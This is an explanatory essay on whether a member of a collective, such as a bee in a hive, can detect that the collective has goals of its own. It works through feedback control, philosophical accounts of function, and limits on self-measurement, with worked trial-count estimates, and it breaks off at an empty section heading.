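# Can a part of a larger system tell whether that system has goals of its own, and how would it find out?

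## What it would mean for a larger system to have a goal of its own

Many systems consist of parts that can observe and act for themselves. Cells make up a body, bees a colony and employees a firm, and bodies, colonies and firms belong to ecosystems and markets. Biologists, engineers and philosophers have long disagreed about which of these systems pursue goals and which merely behave as if they did. Usually the investigator is outside the system, like a scientist who watches a whole colony or raises a whole embryo in a dish. A part of the system has to find out from inside whether the whole is working towards anything.

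Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies how groups of cells build and repair bodies, raises this question in the Levin Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A cell keeps its chemistry steady and lines itself up with its neighbours. It does not understand the aims of the person it is part of, and Levin imagines that even a glimpse of them would horrify it. People may be in the same position within something larger, and Levin writes that we have "no inkling of how to detect what supersystem we may be part of". We also do not know its problem space, which is the set of states a system can move through, such as positions for a walking animal, body shapes for an embryo, temperatures for a hive or prices for a market. Levin does not claim in this passage that people belong to such a supersystem.

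In this report, a member is a part of a larger system that can itself observe and act, so a bee is a member of a hive but a lump of wax is not. The collective is the larger system made up of the members and their interactions. A goal is a state that a system works towards, correcting departures from it and trying other means when one is blocked. A collective's goal is its own when it is not merely the goal of its members, designer or user.

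Much of the difficulty is in deciding what makes a goal the system's own. When a theatre empties after a play, the crowd gets outside, using the side doors if the main one sticks, but each person's wish to go home accounts for everything the crowd does. A body seems different. A salamander that loses part of a leg regrows about as much as it lost, though no single cell has a leg. Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, describes the cells of an embryo as building a self whose memories and goals belong to it and to none of the parts alone. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, propose that parts form an agent when they work together well enough to achieve goals that differ from the parts' own in scale or problem space.

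*The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), the source of the remark about supersystems, also defines individuals by scale. Levin draws an individual's boundary at the most distant events, in space and time, that it can measure and tries to regulate. But scale alone is not enough to give a system its own goal. When a theatre crowd goes home, it empties the theatre, which is a larger outcome than one person's trip home, but the crowd has no goal beyond those of its members. Philosophers discuss the human version of this problem under the name "group agency".

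### Negative feedback and the temperature of a hive

The idea that a goal can be an ordinary physical phenomenon owes much to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between a current state and an intended one.

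In a loop of this kind, the system measures some quantity, compares the measurement with a target value (or "setpoint"), acts to reduce the difference, and measures again. The quantity that the system keeps near its target is the controlled variable, and a disturbance is any outside influence that would move this variable if nothing opposed it. The feedback is negative because the action works against the error. Positive feedback, as Rosenblueth and colleagues point out, adds to the incoming signal and does not correct the error. A heater on a timer has no such loop. It burns for an hour every evening, even in a heatwave, because it receives no signal about the temperature while it runs.

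One number captures how strongly a simple loop resists a disturbance. Let *d* be the distance by which the disturbance would shift the variable if nothing opposed it, and let *e* be the departure that remains once the loop has settled. Suppose that the system pushes back in proportion to the departure, so that every degree of departure calls up *G* degrees' worth of correction. Engineers call *G* the loop gain. The departure that remains is the disturbance minus the correction:

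*e* = *d* − *G* × *e*

Moving the correction to the left-hand side gives *e* × (1 + *G*) = *d*, and therefore

*e* = *d* / (1 + *G*)

A honeybee colony's brood, the eggs, larvae and pupae in the comb, needs steady warmth. Workers heat the comb by shivering their flight muscles and cool it by fanning their wings. Suppose the target is 35 °C, a round figure for a temperature that varies somewhat within any real nest, and a cold spell would cool the brood by 5 °C if the bees did nothing. With a loop gain of 9, the brood cools by only 5 / (1 + 9) = 0.5 °C and settles at 34.5 °C. The bees' extra heat offsets the other 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 °C. The cold spell and the gain are illustrative, not measurements of a living colony.

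The half degree remains because, in a loop this simple, the error itself drives the heating. A brood at exactly 35 °C would prompt no extra heat and would begin to cool. A gain of 99 would cut the error to 0.05 °C, but not to zero. With a gain of zero, the formula gives the full 5 °C, as in comb that the bees have abandoned. A loop can remove the error entirely if its correction keeps building for as long as any error lasts.

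The formula also gives only the final temperature. If the bees waited until the brood had lost all 5 °C and then gave their full response, they would warm it by 9 × 5 = 45 °C and cook it. In a working loop, the heating increases as the temperature falls, until the temperature settles at 34.5 °C. A long delay between measuring and acting can make the temperature swing up and down instead.

The arithmetic does not show where in the hive the loop runs. No bee needs to know the nest's average temperature or have a target of 35 °C for the whole nest. Each worker may warm or cool only the patch of comb in front of her. The steady average could then be a goal of the colony, or it could be the combined result of many bees pursuing their own small goals, much as with the theatre crowd.

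### Standards that can disagree

By one standard, a system has a goal if it measures a variable, compares it with a target value and acts to close the gap. This standard is convenient because one can test it by changing the variable and seeing whether the system corrects the change. Rosenblueth and colleagues make the more cautious claim that purposeful behaviour requires feedback, which allows for feedback without purpose.

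Under a prediction standard, a system has a goal if describing it as having one predicts its behaviour better than a goal-free model does, regardless of the mechanism behind that behaviour. A goal-free model uses only rules, habits or physical forces. The best-known version of this standard is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Levin and Resnik hold a similar view, that a goal exists whenever the tools of fields such as control theory work well for understanding a system.

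Under a history standard, whether a system has a goal depends on how it came to behave as it does. On the selected-effects account, a thing's purpose is the effect for which natural selection favoured its ancestors, so hearts are for pumping blood, not for making a thumping noise. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe selected effects as the usual source of biological norms in philosophical theories of meaning, though they would ground such norms in a system's ability to maintain itself. Under looser versions of the standard, a history of deliberate design also counts.

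| | Corrects departures? | Does a goal predict better? | Right history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | It returns, but nothing measures or compares | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | A little, for someone without the wiring diagram | By design only |
| Hive | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Firm | Often | It depends on the firm | Doubtful |

A ball pushed up any side of a bowl rolls back every time. Gravity and the slope explain this and predict the ball's whole path, so attributing a goal to the ball adds nothing. The Levin Lab FAQ nevertheless credits bowling balls with "nano-goals". Its example is a roller coaster, whose builder has to find a way to get it up the hill but doesn't have to work out how to get it down. That fairly describes what an engineer can safely ignore, but it applies to everything that falls, so it can't help a member tell whether its collective has a goal.

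The thermostat clearly passes the correction test. Levin notes that to steer a circuit like this, one must know how to read and rewrite its target value, but not how the circuit reaches it. That leaves only slightly less to learn, because the full wiring diagram is short. The accounts disagree about the thermostat because an engineer designed it to regulate temperature, but it has no ancestors that natural selection favoured. On either account, the goal belongs to the householder who turns the dial.

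A single target value may replace a description of how thousands of workers in a hive move. Colonies also reproduce by splitting, so selection can favour one colony over another, and it would probably favour those that keep their brood warm. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) offers a different way to single out whole colonies, which is to move a system to a random place within its normal environment and see whether it can maintain itself and reproduce. Beekeepers routinely move whole hives, and the hives prosper. A heart or a large piece of tissue dies unless someone reconnects it in the right position, so it is better seen as part of something that may have goals. The test depends on which environment counts as normal, and Bourrat and Barron admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A system that passes is only a candidate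 for having goals, and they decline to say which candidates really have them.

They also use bees to warn that an account of a system can be simple and easy to use but still put the goal in the wrong place. Biologists once believed that a worker's role was to serve the queen and raise her offspring. Later work replaced this view with one in which the workers collectively control the queen.

The firm is the hardest of the four cases. Levin and Resnik count corporations among agents and profit among goals, and a company could pass the correction test by holding its profit margin near 10 per cent, cutting costs when materials become more expensive and raising its prices when it can cut no further. But if individual managers' bonuses predict the same decisions equally well, attributing a goal to the firm does not improve the forecast. A firm also has a history, with founders who intended something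 and rivals that went bankrupt, but it seldom has parents and offspring in the sense that selected effects require. If the founders' intentions are used as the relevant history instead, the resulting goal belongs to the founders rather than the firm.

So a person could accept every fact about the firm and still reach the opposite verdict by using a different standard. The standards also differ in how easily a member can apply them. A member can often try to change a variable or compare two forecasts, but it may have no way to investigate the ancestry of the system it belongs to.

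### How little is enough, and who decides

Levin and Resnik treat goal-directedness as a family-resemblance concept instead of defining it strictly. Its instances share overlapping features, but no single feature decides whether something counts. They list more than two dozen such features, from sensation and learning to planning and morality. In practice, two of these serve as a minimum. Persistence means that a system keeps working towards a goal for an extended time despite difficulties. Plasticity means that it can reach the goal from different starting points, and that someone can change the goal because it is not entirely hardwired. They say that a thermostat has both and that a chunk of granite or a diamond has neither. They draw the line there to avoid panpsychism, the view that all matter has some degree of mind.

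The hive meets most of this minimum. The bees go on heating through a long night, and they bring the brood back to its usual temperature whether it has become too cold or too hot. It would take an experiment to find out whether the target can be changed. The ball in the bowl also returns to its resting place from any starting point, and a person can move that place by tilting the bowl. So the ball qualifies too, unless "changing the goal" means rewriting something that the system stores and uses.

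The definition of a goal given earlier goes slightly beyond this minimum, because it requires a system to change its means when one is blocked. A thermostat wired to a single furnace has nothing else to try when the furnace fails. Levin and Resnik list having several means as a further feature, which they call diversity. A thermostat is therefore a marginal case, a description they would accept because they think the pursuit of goals comes in degrees. They allow that low-level regulation of the kind that keeps a body's chemistry constant might not need to be described in terms of agency or intelligence. The regulation of a hive's temperature may well be another example.

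The Levin Lab FAQ argues from development that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Every adult with goals was once a fertilised egg, and nobody can identify the hour when the goals appeared. Anyone who draws a sharp line would have to explain what happened in that hour, so the FAQ concludes that it is better to ask how much goal-directedness a thing has than whether it has any. This is a strong argument against a sharp line, but it does not show that everything has some goal-directedness. Teeth also develop gradually, and a fertilised egg has none. The FAQ places even a bowling ball slightly above zero, while Levin and Resnik exclude granite. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a granite ball rolls downhill like any other.

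A more serious objection is that if a system has a goal whenever goal-based tools work well on it, then whether it has one depends on who has the tools. A beekeeper with thermometers and training in control engineering may find that the hive has a goal, while a visitor with neither finds none, and on this view neither seems to be wrong. This is a bigger problem for a member of the system than for an outside scientist, because a bee that couldn't detect its colony's goal would be hard to distinguish from a bee in a colony that had none.

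Levin and Resnik accept that the detection of agency is fallible and "observer-dependent (not objective)", and the FAQ calls any estimate of another system's intelligence an intelligence test for the person who makes it. But they argue that the observer does not decide the result. In their view, the observer has to disturb the system and test whether describing it in terms of goals improves prediction and control, and whether it leads to discoveries that other descriptions would have missed. Complicated or lifelike behaviour is not enough to establish a goal. They also propose comparing the effort an intervention takes with the result it achieves. Their example is an experiment in which a treatment during the first 24 hours set off the regrowth of an animal's leg over a year and a half. They argue that an engineer who achieves such a large result with so little effort has probably found the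 right level at which to deal with the system.

This reply explains how to detect a goal better than it explains what makes one exist. Temperature isn't a matter of opinion just because someone has to use a thermometer to measure it. Likewise, once two observers agree on the variable, the disturbance, the rival goal-free model and the way to score forecasts, they should get the same answer about the hive, whatever their sympathies. They still have to choose the variable, and a poor choice can hide a goal that is there. But Levin and Resnik also say that a goal *exists* where the tools are useful, and Bourrat and Barron give a reason for caution about that claim. It is useful to say that the heart is for pumping blood, or that a gene seeks to multiply, although neither a heart nor a gene passes their test for being a candidate for having goals. Usefulness is therefore good evidence that a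 goal-based description captures something real, but weaker evidence about which system the goal belongs to.

Whether a collective has goals is also a separate question from whether it is conscious. Levin and Resnik state that an agent need not be conscious or even alive, and give viruses, computer programs, corporations and robots as examples. They leave aside the "hard problem" of why some physical processes come with experience. In his 2022 article, however, Levin regards sentience as fundamentally tied to goal-directed activity, only some aspects of which an outside observer can study. Someone who shares that view may take a goal as a clue to sentience, but evidence that a system has a goal does not establish the view itself. If a bee learned for certain that her colony defends a temperature of 35 °C with a loop gain of 9, she could work out how far the brood would cool on a frosty night,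 but she would be no closer to knowing whether the colony feels the cold.

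## What a member can and cannot learn from the inside

A bee would have to learn all of this from inside the colony. She can know only what reaches her nervous system, a minute part of the hive, and she has to experiment with a body that the colony raised and still feeds. Physicists and mathematicians have proved that observers in this position can't have complete knowledge of the whole, but a bee doesn't need complete knowledge to find out whether her colony regulates its temperature.

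### Limits on complete knowledge

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, showed that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or partly by chance. Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, restates the theorem by saying that two states of the whole system look the same to the observer if her own body is in the same state in both. At least one such pair exists whenever the system contains anything besides her. In the classical case, this is because a part has fewer degrees of freedom (features that can vary independently) than the whole.

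A toy hive illustrates the argument. It has ten patches of comb, each warm or cool, and one bee whose nervous system is three on-off switches. The comb has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states and the bee has 2³ = 8, so the hive has 8,192. Her switches can sort these into at most eight groups, so each group contains, on average, at least 1,024 states that look identical to her.

To know whether most of the comb is warm, however, she only needs to distinguish two groups of states. One switch is enough, provided that some process in the hive reliably turns it on when six or more patches are warm. Breuer's theorem implies that some states will look the same to her, but those states need not differ in whether most of the comb is warm.

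No single state of the hive shows whether the colony corrects its temperature, because that depends on what happens after a disturbance. The bee therefore has to keep a record over time, but it can be short. She needs the total and the number of her readings after she has pushed the temperature, and the same two figures for when she has left it alone. The counts take little memory, since sixteen on-off switches are enough to count past 50,000.

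The quantum version is more contentious. Mayburov accepts the theorem but disputes what Breuer inferred from it about which quantum states an observer can tell apart from the inside. Robson (2023), in *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality*, reports disagreement over whether certain impossibility theorems show that a system cannot measure itself, and so adopts that claim as an axiom. This dispute doesn't affect the argument about the bee, because the counting argument is classical.

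Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, derived a limit on answering questions rather than on distinguishing states. He treats anything that observes, predicts or remembers as an "inference device", and writes *u* for a possible history of the universe. A device consists of two functions. The setup function *X*(*u*) gives the device's configuration in that history, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function *Y*(*u*) gives its answer, +1 for yes and −1 for no. A device infers a fact if, for every value the fact might have, some setup makes the device answer "Does it have this value?" correctly in every history that has that setup.

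Every device fails on at least one yes-or-no question, such as "Will you answer no?", where both answers are wrong. Formally, the correct answer is the opposite of the device's own answer, −*Y*(*u*). To be right, the device would need a setup under which *Y*(*u*) = −*Y*(*u*), which is impossible because *Y*(*u*) is always +1 or −1.

Wolpert also gives the question a physical form. At noon, a computer in a deterministic universe is asked whether the universe at midnight will be outside a certain set of states. The set contains every midnight state that follows, by the laws of physics, from a noon state in which the computer's display shows "yes". The universe will be outside the set only if the display does not show "yes", so either answer is wrong. A faster computer would also fail, as would one whose program already contains the correct answer. *Constraints on physical reality arising from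 a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that these limits would hold even if agents could send signals faster than light, because the limits follow from the definition of a device and not from any law of physics.

Wolpert also proves that for any single fact that can vary, some possible device can infer it. So it is not impossible in general to learn whether a colony corrects its temperature, though a bee's body may not be a suitable device. The question she cannot answer correctly is about her own answer, and the warming of the brood hardly depends on what one bee concludes.

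A member powerful enough for the collective to react to its beliefs may be unable to learn even a coarse fact about the collective. Suppose an investment fund tries to find out whether other traders push a share price back to 100 when it moves away, and those traders can see what the fund concludes. If they stop correcting the price whenever the fund concludes that they correct it, and start again whenever it concludes that they don't, the fund will always be wrong.

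Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) reach a similar limit from physics in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*. They assume that a finite system and its finite environment interact weakly enough for each to have its own internal state. The two can then exchange only as much information as the boundary between them can carry. To interpret that information, a system needs a physical standard of comparison, as a surveyor needs a metre stick. Fields and colleagues call this standard a quantum reference frame.

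The proof is another counting argument. A reference frame generally needs more degrees of freedom to function than the number of bits it reads from the boundary. It therefore cannot read enough bits to count its own parts, and so cannot determine everything it does with its inputs. By the same theorem, one component of a system cannot determine the complete input-output behaviour of another, or what causes that behaviour to change. Adding a component to monitor the rest does not help, because the monitor has the same limit.

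Fields and colleagues note that, for classical systems, the result follows from an older theorem by Moore about black boxes, devices that an experimenter can study only through their inputs and outputs. No finite series of measurements can establish what a black box would do in every case. For example, a button may light a lamp on each of the first million presses and sound an alarm on the next.

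This applies equally to a bee who studies the rest of her colony, a beekeeper who studies the colony from outside, and an engineer who studies a thermostat. The engineer can't prove that the thermostat will work on its millionth cycle, but can easily find out that it is regulating the room today. Similarly, the bee can hope to find that the colony opposes small changes in temperature under the conditions she has tried.

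Fields and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion in places, writing that a system's model of itself can only be heuristic and that the system cannot in general test such a model against its own observations. This follows from the proof if they mean a complete model, but it goes too far if they mean any claim a member might make about the whole. For example, a bee can predict that her push will warm the brood by a certain amount and find that it does not, without knowing the colony's full input-output behaviour.

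Large-scale facts about a system can even be easier to find when nobody tries to track the details. The Levin Lab's FAQ suggests that physicists might have missed the deep discoveries of thermodynamics if they had believed around 1900 that they could track every molecule in a gas.

### Where Gödel's theorem applies

Limits on self-knowledge often remind people of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. Any consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.

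Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not apply directly to a hive, because a hive is not a formal system. It would apply to a bee's theory of the hive if she wrote the theory out as a consistent set of axioms that included arithmetic. Some statements in the theory's language could then be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. Gödel's proof constructs one such statement, which is about numbers, and nothing in the proof suggests that "the colony corrects its temperature" would be another. The bee would settle that question by measuring the hive's temperature, not by deduction.

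One corollary of the theorem by Fields and colleagues is that any physical system can receive inputs that it cannot predict. They call this an analogue of Gödel's theorem, with "received" corresponding to "true" and "predicted" to "provable", but the corollary needs its own proof, which they give. Wolpert likewise compares his result with the halting theorem, which shows that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. The resemblance is closer here, because both proofs construct a case in which a device's answer makes itself wrong, but Wolpert's result still rests on his own definitions. In *John von Neumann met Kurt Gödel* (1999), Breuer considers whether self-reference lies behind both Gödel's theorem and the measurement problem in quantum mechanics.

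Anyone who cites Gödel to argue that people could never detect a larger system's goals is using an analogy. To turn it into a proof, they would have to show that the system's goals are among the facts a member cannot learn.

### How many trials a bee would need

The practical limits are more serious, and the easiest to quantify is a member's weakness. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that one bee's shivering would warm the brood by 0.01 °C if nothing opposed her. If the colony has a loop gain of 9, the brood will warm by 0.01 / (1 + 9) = 0.001 °C instead. To find out whether anything is counteracting her warming, she has to tell these two shifts apart, and they differ by Δ = 0.009 °C. The temperature also varies from trial to trial for other reasons, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 °C.

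She takes *n* readings after pushing and *n* readings without pushing, and compares the two averages. If the trials are independent of one another, the number she needs of each kind is

*n* = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × σ² / Δ²

The 2 is there because she subtracts one noisy average from another. The values of *z* come from the normal distribution and reflect how often she is willing to be wrong. A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level has *z*₁ = 1.96, which means that if nothing corrects her push, she will wrongly reject that explanation one time in twenty. A power of 80 per cent has *z*₂ = 0.84, which means that if the gain really is 9, she will detect the correction four times in five. Therefore

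*n* = 2 × 2.80² × 0.5² / 0.009² ≈ 48,400

She needs that many trials with the push and the same number without it. At ten minutes each, the trials would take nearly two years without a break, but a summer worker bee lives for about six weeks.

A hundred bees could divide the work by taking turns to push and pooling their records, so that each did about 484 trials of each kind. They would do far better to push at the same time. The uncorrected shift would then be 1 °C and the corrected shift 0.1 °C, a difference of 0.9 °C. Because the number of trials depends on the square of the difference, a push a hundred times as strong needs only a ten-thousandth as many:

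*n* = 2 × 2.80² × 0.5² / 0.9² ≈ 4.8

Five of each would be enough, assuming the bees already know how noisy the temperature is. If they had to estimate the noise from the same few readings, they would need slightly more.

| Who pushes | What they want to tell apart | Difference (°C) | Trials of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bee | No correction and a gain of 9 | 0.009 | 48,400 |
| A hundred bees in turn | No correction and a gain of 9 | 0.009 | 484 per bee |
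| A hundred bees together | No correction and a gain of 9 | 0.9 | 5 |
| One bee | A gain of 9 and perfect correction | 0.001 | 3,920,000 |
| A hundred bees together | A gain of 9 and perfect correction | 0.1 | 392 |

Detecting opposition takes much less time than measuring its exact strength. The hundred bees could learn in under two hours that something opposes them, but they would need more than five days to tell whether it removes nine-tenths of their push or all of it.

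In every case, the bees have to know how far the push would move the temperature if nothing opposed it. Otherwise, a shift of 0.001 °C could mean either a strong correction or a weak push. They might measure this by repeating the experiment on comb the colony has abandoned.

### Members that are part of what they test

Pushing together can distort the result, because the bees who push may be the same ones who would normally correct the temperature. The formula does not account for this. Suppose 200 workers share the colony's heating and cooling equally and together produce a gain of 9. If 100 of them stop to join the experiment, the gain falls to 4.5. A push of 1 °C then shifts the temperature by 1 / 5.5 = 0.18 °C instead of 0.1 °C, so the colony appears to regulate itself less well than it normally does. If all 200 join, no bees are left to correct the temperature and the push has its full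 effect, so the bees would wrongly conclude that their colony does not regulate its temperature.

The bees also need a cue to push at the same moment. If they all respond to a cold draught, the draught also affects the temperature, and their records will mix its effect with their own. A heater would avoid both problems. It could supply the whole 1 °C, on a schedule unrelated to the weather, while every worker carried on as usual.

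Even a bee who works alone normally shivers because the brood is cold, so her shivering may not be independent of the nest's temperature. If the nest is on average 0.2 °C below its usual temperature at those times, she will record temperatures about 0.2 °C lower when she shivers than when she doesn't. She could easily conclude that shivering cools the comb, and more trials would only make her more confident of this mistake.

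She can fix this by randomising. Before each trial, she uses something like a coin toss to decide whether to push, and follows the result however cold the brood is. The two sets of trials then differ systematically only in whether she pushed. This works only if nothing that affects the temperature also affects the coin.

Fields and colleagues use a similar condition in their framework, where two systems count as separate only if each is free to choose what it measures. If one system's choices fix the other's, the two are entangled and there is no independent observer. A member whose every choice came from the collective would be in much the same position. No experiment can rule out a collective that controls its members' coin flips as well as their habits, but such control would require far more influence than keeping a nest warm does.

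A member also cannot rely on introspection to find out which of its actions the collective caused. Fields and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people asked to explain their own behaviour drew on common theories about its causes rather than the actual causes. An employee may believe that she cut her prices on her own initiative when the firm's bonus scheme led her to do it. An experiment with randomised price cuts does not require her to know why she made the earlier cut.

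### Too little time and too narrow a view

A system may take longer to correct a disturbance than a member lives. Suppose that a disturbed ecosystem returns exponentially to its earlier state, with a time constant τ of 1,000 years. After *t* years it has made up a fraction 1 − e^(−*t*/τ) of the difference, which is about 8 per cent over an 80-year life. With any noise in the measurements, a person who watched from birth to death could easily conclude that there was no correction.

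Members can make up for their short lives by passing records down, as long as each generation measures the same thing in the same way. Those who inherit the records need to know how their predecessors made each measurement as well as the result. In Wolpert's theory, one device may correctly report a second device's conclusion, and the second may be able to infer some fact, without the first being able to infer it. This can happen because the second device might have been set up to answer a different question. Members should also consider who kept the records, since a firm that wants to look stable may not preserve the figures from its worst years.

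A bee also sees only a small part of the nest. If her own patch of comb stays warm, she can't assume that the colony keeps the whole nest warm, since the patches at the edge may be cooling. Readings from many places would help with this and reduce the noise. If their errors are independent, the average of a hundred readings has a tenth of the noise of one reading, which would cut the number of trials needed by a factor of a hundred. In practice, neighbouring patches warm and cool together, so the saving would be smaller.

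A more precise thermometer may not help much. If the half degree of noise comes from real changes in the nest and not from measurement error, the bee will still need 48,400 trials of each kind, even with a perfect thermometer. A second thermometer outside the nest would be more useful. If the weather accounted for three-quarters of the variance, she could subtract its effect and would need only a quarter as many trials, about 12,100 of each kind.

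### Not knowing what to measure

So far, the bee has known to measure temperature, but people who wonder whether they belong to a larger system don't know what problem space it would work in. The Levin Lab FAQ attributes part of this difficulty to our senses, which evolved to track medium-sized objects moving at medium speeds. We readily notice intelligence in an animal that walks around an obstacle. The FAQ suggests that if we could feel our blood chemistry as directly as we see movement, we would recognise the pancreas's behaviour as intelligent just as readily.

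More data would not necessarily fill this gap. The FAQ gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Some patterns, called gliders, keep their shape as they move across the grid, and people have used streams of them to build working computers. Someone who knew the rules but had no concept of a moving object could predict every square correctly and still never think of building such a computer. Similarly, a member might know a great deal about its neighbours and still lack the concept for the variable that the collective controls.

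Without the right concept, a member can try many variables in turn, but some may appear to pass by chance. If it tests 100 variables at the 5 per cent level and nothing corrects any of them, it should expect about five false alarms. Dividing the 5 per cent among the tests reduces the chance of even one false alarm to 5 per cent or less. This raises *z*₁ from 1.96 to 3.48 and requires only about 2.4 times as many trials for each variable. But the member can test only variables that it has thought of and can measure.

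A member may be able to detect a goal that it can't share. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) distinguish what an agent can sense and affect from the largest goal it can pursue. They suggest that a dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. If this distinction is right, a bee could discover that something keeps the whole nest at 35 °C, even if controlling the whole nest's temperature could never be her own goal.

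### Signals with no mark of origin

To learn from its experiments, a member has to know which changes its own actions caused. Cells in a tissue can lose this information. Many of them are joined by gap junctions, channels that connect the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. A hormone from elsewhere usually has to bind to a receptor, which gives the cell some sign that the signal came from outside. But a calcium ion that enters through a gap junction is identical to one released from the cell's own stores. Once the two mix, a cell that responds only to the total amount of calcium cannot tell its neighbour's signal from its own.

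Fields and colleagues describe a similar problem in networks of genes that regulate one another's activity. These networks respond to a few messenger molecules that carry only a very coarse summary of the cell's state, so they cannot distinguish a change that began outside the cell from one that began inside it. Immune systems cannot detect a molecule's origin directly either. They recognise molecules by their structure, and in autoimmune disease they attack the body's own molecules.

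The bee also cannot tell from the warmth of the comb whether she, her neighbour or the sun produced it. She can test for her own contribution by shivering in a random pattern and looking for the same pattern in the temperature. There are over a million possible sequences of 20 shivers and rests, so her neighbours are very unlikely to produce the same one by accident. They might still copy her. If they began to shiver whenever she did, the pattern would show that she had started something but not how much of the heat was hers. A cell can also close its gap junctions for a while and see which signals continue, but this cuts it off from the network it is trying to study.

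### One collective or many

A member could reduce many of these difficulties if it could compare its collective with others. A bee with access to a hundred hives could change the temperature in some and leave the rest alone. It could also change the temperature in abandoned nests to measure the effect when no colony corrects it. An employee can change jobs or read rival firms' accounts to see whether other firms also hold their profit margins steady when costs rise. A cell has less opportunity to compare because it can seldom move to another body.

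We have only one biosphere to study. The Levin Lab FAQ makes a related complaint about biology, that life on Earth is a single example full of historical accidents, and that generalizing from it is like testing a theory on the data that suggested it. Levin's group gets around this by building new living things and putting cells in situations they have never encountered. Nobody can build a second biosphere for comparison, though researchers can compare parts of this one, such as separate islands or lakes, and compare the present with the geological record. Those comparisons can show whether a variable tends to recover after a disturbance. But no one has bred biospheres or selected the ones that recovered best, so if this one does regulate something, the ability must have arisen some other way.

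## Where a goal could come from in a system with no evolutionary history

A biologist has a good idea of an animal's goals before running any tests. Animals that failed to feed themselves, escape predators or reproduce left few descendants, so living animals probably pursue food, safety and mates. The same reasoning applies to a honeybee colony. Selection probably favoured colonies that kept their brood warm, which gives a biologist a reason to test whether a colony regulates its temperature and a likely explanation if it does.

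Evolutionary history can't guide someone looking for goals in the biosphere, or in a market that opened last week, because neither descends from a line of similar systems that outlasted their rivals. If the system does regulate something, its members don't know where to look, and they may struggle to explain the regulation even after they find it. Some philosophers go further and argue that nothing can have a purpose without the right kind of history.

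### Purposes that depend on the past

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function explains why the thing is there. The function of X is Z, he argued, if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from their having hearts. Christopher Boorse objected that this analysis gives functions to things that have none. In his example, a scientist notices a leak in a gas hose but passes out from the fumes before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there, so the leak meets both of Wright's conditions.

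Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided this result by appealing to ancestry, which gave the selected-effects account its modern form. For Millikan, a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things and exists partly because of what those earlier things did. Neander ties functions more closely to natural selection. The leak is not a copy of earlier leaks, so it has no function. The account also explains how something can have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because pumping kept its owner's ancestors alive.

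Donald Davidson supplied the best-known test case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and destroys Davidson, and by coincidence it turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and behaves just as Davidson would have. Davidson was interested in whether Swampman's words and thoughts would mean anything, but Swampman's heart raises the same problem. It pumps blood, but no ancestor's heart helps explain why it exists, so on the selected-effects account it isn't for pumping blood or anything else. Defenders usually accept this and reply that their theory is about real organisms, which don't arise this way.

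Real collectives can be almost as new as Swampman. Bee suppliers make up packages by shaking workers out of several hives and adding an unrelated queen. Suppose a beekeeper tips a package into an empty hive, adds a comb of brood from elsewhere, and finds the next day that the bees are holding the brood near 35 °C. This colony has no parent colony, but its workers descend from bees whose colonies did better because workers warmed cold brood. The selected-effects account can therefore give the warming a purpose through the workers' ancestry. It cannot do this for a market that opened yesterday, even if the price of a share returns to 100 after every shock, because steady share prices did not help the traders' ancestors reproduce.

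The market could still have a goal in the relevant sense, and so could Swampman. When he is thirsty he will look for water, and if the bathroom tap is dry he will try the kitchen. However he came to exist, he corrects a shortage and changes his means when one fails. Levin and Resnik similarly distinguish between history, which gives a distal explanation of goal-directed behaviour, and the information a system stores and processes, which gives the proximate one. The lack of an evolutionary history therefore gives a member reason to doubt that the collective regulates anything, but doesn't show that it can't.

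### Purposes that depend on self-maintenance

In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009), Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno offered an alternative based on how a system works now. On their account, a part has a function if it helps to maintain the organisation of the whole and that organisation produces and maintains the part. They also require the whole to have different parts that contribute in different ways. A candle flame maintains itself, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but its parts have no functions because they don't make different contributions.

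Swampman's heart passes this test as soon as it starts keeping him alive, because the body that depends on the heart also feeds and repairs it. The package of bees passes too, because the workers warm the brood, which grows into the next workers. A thermostat fails because the warmth of the room doesn't help maintain the thermostat.

A member without a history to consult can use this account to decide where to look. Whatever the collective needs in order to keep going, such as the right brood temperature in a hive or cash in a firm, is a good candidate for something it regulates. But a member who relies on this account can see regulation where there is none, and can overlook goals that don't help the collective keep going. A skull helps to keep an animal alive without measuring or correcting anything. And self-maintenance alone would not lead anyone to expect a bee colony to reproduce as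 it does, because the old queen leaves with many of the workers, which weakens the colony that stays behind.

### New collectives made from old cells

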